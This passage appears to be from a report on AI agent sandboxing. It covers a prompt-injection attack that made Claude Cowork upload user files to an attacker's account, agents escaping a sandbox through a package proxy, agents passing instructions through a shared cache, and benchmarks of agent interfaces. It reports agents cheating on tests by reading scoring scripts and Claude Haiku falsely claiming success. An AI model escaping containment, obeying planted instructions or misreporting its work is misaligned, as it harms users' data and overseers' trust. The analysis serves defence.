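Defences in the model could sometimes stop the attack, so Anthropic's claim that they couldn't have helped, because there was nothing unusual for them to catch, is probably too strong. Claude refused many of Rehberger's attempts, apparently because an API key in the text looked suspicious, but an attacker can keep trying, and he eventually found a version that worked. PromptArmor's main demonstration used Haiku, a smaller model, but Opus 4.5, which is harder to manipulate, also uploaded customer records in a separate test.

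### Accepting only the session's own token

Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects the contents of requests to Anthropic's API as well as their destination. Each virtual machine gets its own session token, which has fewer permissions than the user. The proxy passes only requests that carry this token, so it rejects those made with the attacker's key. Rehberger had proposed much the same rule in October, that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

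The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch a web address for the agent. Otherwise, the agent might reach a forbidden website through a permitted server. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, describes agents that did something similar in tests, reaching outside websites through the search and retrieval functions of a model provider's API, the only network service their sandbox allowed.

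Anthropic's servers couldn't have made the check, because a request from Cowork looks like a request from any other customer's program and the attacker's key is valid. Only software in the virtual machine can identify the request as coming from this user's session. However, an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might also be able to interfere with a proxy running inside it.

### What one entry on an allowlist adds

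Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now describes an entry as a "capability grant" because it allows every function reachable at the domain. When Anthropic allowed its own domain, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

In the first section's notation, let *S(d)* be the functions that the service at domain *d* offers, and let *K* be the set of credentials that the agent can put in a request. Write *e(f, k)* for the effect of calling function *f* with credential *k*. Adding *d* to the allowlist then gives

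*R(I ∪ {d}) ⊇ R(I) ∪ { e(f, k) : f ∈ S(d), k ∈ K }*

The new set can be larger than the union on the right because the agent can combine old and new functions. Cowork could already read the user's files, which was harmless by itself, but the new domain gave it a way to send them elsewhere.

Before the repair, *K* included any key the agent could read, even one in a stranger's document. For Anthropic's domain, the repair reduces *K* to the session's token. An upload made with that token would go to the user's own account, where the attacker can't read it. The agent can still call any function the token permits, so the repair depends on the token's permissions as well as the proxy.

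In the systems that Miller and colleagues favour, an attacker can't give a program a capability just by sending it text. An API key is text, though, so an attacker could supply one by writing it in a file.

The set *S(d)* can grow after an administrator approves the domain, as it can with Cloudflare's server for its own API. Anthropic similarly warns that remote tools can change their behaviour at any time after a user approves them.

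### Four ways to give an agent network access

The choice of network access determines how much of a service the agent can use, and also how much ordinary work fails.

| Network access | What the agent can reach | Can it install packages? | Who maintains it? | Would it have stopped the upload? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside the sandbox | No, so useful software must come preinstalled | Whoever builds the sandbox | Yes |
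| A list of domains | Every function at each domain, with any account | Yes, from listed sources | The vendor, an administrator or the user | Only without Anthropic's API on the list |
| A proxy that understands requests | Requests that satisfy its rules | Yes, if the rules cover the package source | Someone who follows changes in each service | Yes, if it checks the account |
| Named functions only | The operations the developer supplied | Only through a function written for this | The developer of the functions | Yes, if the agent can't choose the account |

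Agents without internet access can still analyse data, process files and create documents with preinstalled packages, according to Cassidy's *Code sandbox*, the documentation for a workplace agent. But if a task needs a missing library for charts or PDFs, the agent can't download it. Geordie AI's *Six practical security and governance steps for adopting Claude Cowork* says that new Enterprise organizations start with internet access switched off, while Team organizations start with access to package managers.

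Domain lists are popular partly because vendors can prepare them in advance. GitHub's *Network Permissions* offers ready-made groups of domains for uses such as Python, Rust and Linux packages, and allows GitHub's own domains by default. Another Anthropic product, which can retrieve scientific articles, lets users turn off any group of domains except the one for package management. Anthropic's *Network requirements* warns that some full-text downloads will fail on a network with an allowlist, because the free copy of an article could be on almost any website. When a download fails for this reason, someone has to add another domain or do without the article.

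People can also upload to package sources such as PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. Willison recounts that a Claude model published a malicious package there during a security evaluation that was connected to the internet by mistake, and that the package ran on 15 systems. Rehberger suspected that other domains on claude.ai's list would also allow data to leave. Anthropic's published fix covers only traffic to its own API. According to Anthropic's documentation, Cowork's list of allowed hosts determines by name which hosts the agent's tools can reach.

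A list of approved sites can be less safe than the usual advice suggests. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* makes network restrictions mandatory and says blocking access to arbitrary sites prevents data theft unless the attacker has additional exploits. The Cowork attacker didn't need to exploit a bug in the virtual machine or the API, because the approved site already accepted uploads.

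A proxy that inspects the contents of requests can allow downloads from a service while blocking uploads to it. With encrypted traffic, it has to decrypt the requests first, and some programs reject connections that a proxy has intercepted. Its rules, like ceLLMate's website descriptions, also need updating when a service changes its API.

How the proxy handles credentials matters as much as whether it reads them. Willison describes a hosted sandbox from Deno in which the agent's program receives only a placeholder for an API key. When the program contacts an approved host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key. This keeps the user's key secret, but it wouldn't by itself have prevented the Cowork upload, because the attacker wanted the agent to use a different key. The proxy would also have had to reject keys it hadn't supplied.

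Named functions, as in Code Mode, avoid the problem if the host chooses the account. For example, `save_file(file)` has no argument for a key, so the attacker's key can't affect where the file goes. But a developer would have to write a separate function for installing packages and decide which sources it can use. A function that accepts any web address and any headers would have the same problem as the proxy.

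Whichever method an organization chooses, it has to cover all of the agent's routes to the network. Cowork now runs its agent loop outside the virtual machine. According to Geordie AI, web search, web fetching and connectors bypass the virtual machine's network setting and have their own controls. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, however, says that the application enforces the organization's network settings for the agent loop, including web fetches. An administrator would do well to test this before relying on it. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that sessions can also run on Anthropic's infrastructure instead of the user's computer, so a test on one laptop may not cover every session.

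### Whether sandboxing is enough

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems after leaving a test environment through the one network service they could reach, a proxy for downloading software packages. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) takes up the question this incident raised. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes his role as mostly refereeing other people's arguments.

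Some commentators blame the particular sandbox for the incident. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes an open-weight model from 2025 could have escaped in a similar way with the right harness, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, calls the escape a distraction and argues that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox.

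Green's account partly supports them. An OpenAI team saw suspicious activity by an agent in late May but did nothing about it. However, the agents got out through previously unknown faults in the package proxy, so no setting could have removed them. Better configuration could still have limited what the agents reached afterwards.

Others, including Schneier, doubt that ordinary isolation is strong enough. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, wants stronger sandboxes, and his group has worked on software and hardware to make them harder to escape. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he points out that outsiders can't fully verify the companies' accounts of their incidents. That makes it hard to judge how much a better sandbox would have helped.

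A sandbox that was harder to bypass wouldn't have helped Cowork's users, though. The Coder executive recommends a scoring system that rates the strength of each sandbox layer from 0, for no enforcement, to 4, for limits built into its structure. Cowork's original proxy might have scored well on strength, because nobody bypassed it. The fact that it checked too little would have to show up in the system's separate score for granularity.

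CoSAI makes this distinction using an Australian user's agent that was booking a gym class. The agent had legitimate access to the gym's booking service but used that access to cancel a stranger's reservation. CoSAI argues that isolation couldn't have prevented this, and that permissions should specify whose reservation an agent may change as well as which service it may call. The gym's server should have made this check itself, since it held the reservations and could identify whose they were. In Cowork's case, the server lacked the necessary information, so the sandbox had to make the check.

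Sandboxes are still worth using despite these problems. After reporting an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that he says works 80% of the time, Rehberger recommends isolating unattended agents, restricting their network access, monitoring them and keeping credentials away from them. Willison agrees. But Cowork already kept the user's credentials outside its virtual machine and restricted the network, and monitoring might not have caught the theft either. Anthropic notes that when a planted instruction makes an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized API call.

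Isolating each agent may not contain a group of them. In a passage Willison quotes, Green describes agents in separate sandboxes that left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. He warns that personal agents connected by email or shared documents would provide the conditions for a worm, an attack that spreads itself from one system to the next.

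A shared cache could also let one office assistant leave salary data for another to send, even if neither could leak it alone. Giving each agent its own cache would prevent this, though some files would be downloaded more than once. Agents could still pass data through email, because an agent that handles its user's email has to read messages that other people's agents wrote.

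## Experiments that change the interface and keep the model

An agent usually completes fewer tasks when it is restricted. CaMeL's results on AgentDojo are one example, but CaMeL changes how the agent plans as well as what it can do. Experiments that give the same model the same tasks through different interfaces measure the effect of a restriction more directly.

A narrow interface can hurt an agent's performance in three ways. It makes a task impossible if the task needs an effect outside *R(I)*, the set of effects the agent can reach. It may also leave a task possible but require more steps or tokens. The model may also mishandle the interface and fail a task that the interface permits, for example by writing a malformed call. A better model can reduce mishandling, but no model can complete an impossible task. Success rates combine failures from mishandling with failures on impossible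 tasks, so researchers who want to isolate mishandling have to compare interfaces with the same *R(I)*.

### A general computer for questions outside programming

*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with and without a general-purpose computer in six areas other than programming. In the baseline condition, the model wrote its answer directly, without tools. In the other, it could run shell commands and edit files for up to 100 turns in a Docker container with Linux, Python, scientific libraries and internet access. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost with the computer.

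| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Exact instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
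| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models benefit consistently. This is slightly overstated, since GPT-5 did worse with the computer in biomedicine and MiniMax did worse with it in following instructions. It is also partly circular, because they define strong models as those that do better with the computer. Ability without tools predicts the gains poorly. In mathematics, Qwen3-Coder scored 26.0% without the computer, well below Qwen3-4B's 46.0%, yet it gained the most. Qwen3-Coder is specialized for programming, so skill with code probably mattered more than general ability.

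One task was to write three sentences about medieval history that had the same number of characters and no words in common. A model wrote a program to test combinations of sentences and found 363 that qualified. A chemistry task gave only the names of compounds, so a model installed Java and a program that converts names into molecular structures. A developer choosing a fixed list of functions could easily have left out that converter.

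Qwen3-4B averaged 23.7 turns per task with the computer, compared with 12.6 for the other models, but rarely used those turns to calculate, work with files or fetch anything. Cheng and colleagues then trained it in the same kind of container, on general reading tasks instead of mathematics. Its mathematics score with the computer rose from 32.5% to 53.3%, and its average fell to 7.0 turns. The interface had not changed, so at least 20.8 points of the original shortfall were due to the model.

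The study also measured token use for four of the models. Working from files greatly reduced the tokens needed for long documents. Qwen3-Coder, for example, went from about 103,000 tokens per question to 13,000. Most other questions needed more tokens with the computer, and DeepSeek's chemistry questions went from 3,600 tokens to 22,000. The overall reduction of 16% to 51% therefore depends on how many long documents the test includes.

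All the benchmark answers were text, so a model without tools could in principle have given any of them. Some of the study's other demonstrations, such as producing an 11-second video file, would have been impossible without the computer. But the study compares having a computer with having no tools at all, so it provides little evidence for choosing between a wide interface and a narrow one.

### A shell and a catalogue of office functions

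In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with five interfaces, keeping the task text, basic prompt and stopping rules the same. They used two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany has 174 tasks at a simulated software company, where agents use four online services and can message coworkers played by another model. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

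In the narrowest interface, the agent called named functions one at a time, from a catalogue of 60 for TheAgentCompany and 20 for APEX-Agents. In another, the agent wrote programs that could call only those functions, as in Code Mode. The remaining three interfaces included a shell. The scores below include partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
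|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue, single calls | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Catalogue, called from programs | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Shell | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Shell and catalogue | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| Shell and tools the agent saved | 67.1% | 66.4% | 46.9% | 45.9% |

The shell alone beat single calls in all four comparisons and used between 19% and 72% fewer tokens. For Opus on TheAgentCompany, the estimated cost of a task fell from $1.20 to $0.37. Adding the catalogue to the shell made no detectable difference to the scores.

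Some of the gap on TheAgentCompany probably comes from tasks that were impossible or nearly impossible with the catalogue. Its functions can read and write files in the agent's workspace, but none runs a program, so an agent can't test its code. Scores differed most between the interfaces on software engineering tasks and were about the same on APEX-Agents' corporate law tasks, which mostly involve reading and writing documents. TheAgentCompany had no catalogue of its own, so Mak and colleagues wrote one, and a more extensive catalogue might have narrowed the gap.

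Mishandling also contributed. On TheAgentCompany, 65.2% of runs of the agents' catalogue programs reported success, against 92.1% of shell calls. How developers package functions can matter even when the functions do the same things. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026), a comparison of MCP and command-line tools, cites earlier work on office automation in which packaging explained a substantial part of the difference between the two. Mak and colleagues' token counts measure the extra work directly, but their scores can't fully separate impossible tasks from mishandled ones.

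### Programs and single calls

CodeAct, a 2024 system by Wang and colleagues, was an early test of agents that act by writing code. According to Patel and colleagues, it raised success by up to 20% on tasks that needed several tools and took 30% fewer turns.

Patel and colleagues' own comparison isolates mishandling almost completely. They gave 14 models the same functions in both formats, single calls and programs, on 309 test items. The functions only recorded their arguments, so the score depended on whether the model wrote the right calls. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.2% with single calls and 82.8% with programs. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 20 to 27 points lower with programs. They tended to write a backslash and the letter *n* where the script needed a line break, which crashed any script longer than one line.

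Patel and colleagues think newer generations of models have overcome this problem. However, GPT-5.4-mini came out seven months after GPT-5, which did better with programs than with single calls. A model's size or training may matter as much as its age.

Results vary more when the functions do real work. In Rai's simulated company, programs clearly helped two of three smaller models. In Mak and colleagues' tests, programs raised the score only for Opus on TheAgentCompany, but they used 15% to 57% fewer tokens in every comparison.

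Anthropic and Cloudflare reported large token savings from having agents act by writing code, but *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) points out that neither company's posts included a test on a coding benchmark. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on coding tasks in *The Devil Is in the Interface*. They gave three models 65 real software issues to fix, with ten attempts at each, through six interfaces that offered similar abilities. Agents that could act only by writing Python fixed about as many issues as agents with only a shell, but took 41.6% fewer steps and used 56.3% fewer tokens.

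Tokens fell more than steps because the harness sends the model the whole history again at each step. If the original prompt has *q* tokens and each step adds *m* more, the model reads a total of

*qT + mT(T − 1)/2*

tokens over *T* steps. Cutting the steps by 41.6% reduces the tokens spent on rereading the prompt by the same percentage, and those spent on rereading the history by about 66%. The measured saving falls between the two, as it should if each step adds roughly the same amount.

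### Function calls and the screen

An agent that uses functions can do only what the developers have exposed, whereas a person can do almost anything an application allows through its screen. *MCPWorld* (2025), a testbed for agents that use the screen, functions or both, notes this limit. Giving an agent only functions can therefore make some tasks impossible, while a screen is more likely to make them long or easy to get wrong. *Beyond Browsing* (2024) found that web agents did better when they could call a website's API than when they could only browse.

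The advantage of API access over screen control seems to be shrinking. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) compares screen control with function calls on tasks from four competitions, using Gemini Flash models. Each comparison used the same model, task inputs and software operations, so score differences should mainly reflect how well the model handled the interface. The two interfaces scored within four points of each other, and screen control was ahead in two of the four competitions. The paper also cites work in which the API advantage narrowed over successive Claude models. These scores don't measure the number of steps, and the researchers expect the two interfaces to differ in efficiency.

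Agents also don't always use the functions they have. OSWorld-MCP (2025) adds MCP tools to a benchmark of desktop tasks that agents can also do through the screen. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) reports that even strong models used the tools in only 36.3% of tasks. It also cites a finding by the developers of a system trained to combine tools with screen control that simply adding MCP tools could make a screen agent worse.

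Adding a shell doesn't necessarily help an agent that controls the screen. On the 184 tasks of *MyPCBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini fully completed 18.5% with screen control alone and 19.0% when it also had a shell, a difference too small to mean much. Mak and colleagues found large gains from a shell in agents that otherwise had only a catalogue, but an agent that can already click through every application probably has less to gain.

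### SWE-agent's commands and the plain shell

SWE-agent, a coding agent from 2024, did better with a small set of purpose-built commands than with a plain shell, which seems to contradict Mak and colleagues' result. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes commands for searching a project, viewing files, editing code and running tests. Yet mini-SWE-agent, a later system from SWE-agent's developers, has only a shell and also does well.

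Stronger models are an obvious explanation, and Xu and colleagues' experiment partly tests it. One of their interfaces adds commands to the shell for searching, viewing, replacing text and creating files. The shell can already do all of this, so the commands don't change what the agent can access. They made little difference to the overall share of successful attempts, but they made success more consistent.

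Xu and colleagues measure consistency as the chance that *k* attempts, drawn at random from those made on an issue, all succeed. If *c* of ten attempts succeeded, this is

*pass^k = C(c, k) / C(10, k)*

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. An agent that succeeds in nine attempts out of ten gets only 0.5 for *k* = 5, so the measure punishes occasional mistakes heavily.

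| Model | Shell only, *k* = 5 | Shell and commands, *k* = 5 | Errors per attempt with shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.046 | 0.106 | 3.11 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.290 | 0.304 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.54 |

The errors in the last column are mistakes in using the computer, such as a malformed command or an edit that breaks the program. With the extra commands, Qwen's broken edits fell from 1.64 per attempt to 0.19, and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. The two stronger models made few of these mistakes even without the extra commands. The commands also increased their token use, because they split up work that these models would have combined in one shell command.

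*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found a similar pattern when agents worked on an Android phone through a shell. Adding four command-line tools raised GPT-5.3 Codex's success rate by 11.8 points in one harness and 14.3 in another. No other combination of model and harness changed by more than 1.4 points. The tools helped partly by handling quotation marks, which the model often got wrong in its shell commands. GPT-5.3 Codex was the weakest model in this test, but OpenAI designed it for coding, so the result probably reflects its skill with this particular shell more than its general ability.

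Better models therefore probably explain much of the change between SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent, though the evidence is indirect because neither experiment ran SWE-agent's original commands with both a 2024 model and a current one. Mak and colleagues also note that developers now train leading models to use a shell, so the improvement may be specific to shells.

Purpose-built commands can still be useful. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) lets agents read and edit code by its structure, for example one function at a time, instead of searching for the exact text to replace. This reduced model calls by up to 20.2%, with the largest reduction for GPT-5-mini.

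SWE-agent is weaker evidence for narrow interfaces than it first appears. Xu and colleagues group it with agents that have a shell as well as special commands. The special commands made common actions easier to get right, but they didn't limit the agent to those actions.

### Shorter lists and unfamiliar functions

Rai's study has a better example of a narrower interface helping. In one condition, a separate model called a router read each task and chose which of the company's 42 tools the agent would see. With ordinary tool calls, the router raised the success rate of Nemotron, the weakest of the three agents, by 20.2 percentage points, while the other two showed no clear gain. Rai could not confirm that a router helped agents that already called their tools from programs.

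A trained version of the router offered an average of 2.6 tools and left out a necessary one in 3 of 119 tasks. The agent cannot complete a task with a necessary tool missing unless it can get the full list some other way.

Another way to restrict an agent is to set the order of its steps in advance. *SWE-MILE* describes Agentless, a coding system that always locates the fault, repairs it and then checks the repair, instead of letting the model choose its next action. Agentless achieved results competitive with those of more open-ended agents. The approach suits software repair because most repairs follow the same sequence, but an office assistant's tasks vary much more.

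A developer's own functions are also less familiar to models than shell commands. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) measured how much documentation helps with unfamiliar functions. Nine models wrote code to operate copies of Slack, Google Calendar, the file service Box and the project tracker Linear. The interface stayed the same, but only some runs included documentation for the service.

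The documentation raised the share of tasks completed by an average of 7.0 percentage points. It helped most on tasks involving Box's Hubs, which organize shared content, raising scores by 19.0 points, compared with 3.4 for other Box tasks. Box released functions for Hubs in July 2025, after the training data for most of the models ended. Without the documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to organize files using an older feature, failed, and then reported that it had succeeded. With the documentation, it found the right functions and completed the task.

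All these functions were available in both conditions, so the extra failures without documentation came from using them incorrectly. The first tests of a new interface may therefore overestimate how many failures it will cause once it is well documented and models have practiced using it.

### Measuring success and side effects together

None of the interface comparisons above reports how often agents caused forbidden effects, but Mak and colleagues encountered some while preparing their tests. Agents with a shell took answers from the benchmark's public scoring scripts instead of doing the work, or read the simulated coworkers' files instead of asking the coworkers. Mak and colleagues blocked access to the scripts and encrypted the coworkers' information before the reported runs, so the published scores don't show how often agents would have cheated without these safeguards.

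The AgentDojo tests of CaMeL count both successful attacks and completed tasks, but they compare defences rather than interfaces ranging from functions to shells.

Pysklo and colleagues' scoring method could help fill this gap. It compares each service's database before and after a task and gives no credit if the agent made any change the task didn't call for. An agent that files a document correctly but also deletes an unrelated one gets zero. The method can't detect an agent that only reads a salary file, because reading leaves the database unchanged. A test of containment would also need a record of what the agent read and where it sent data.
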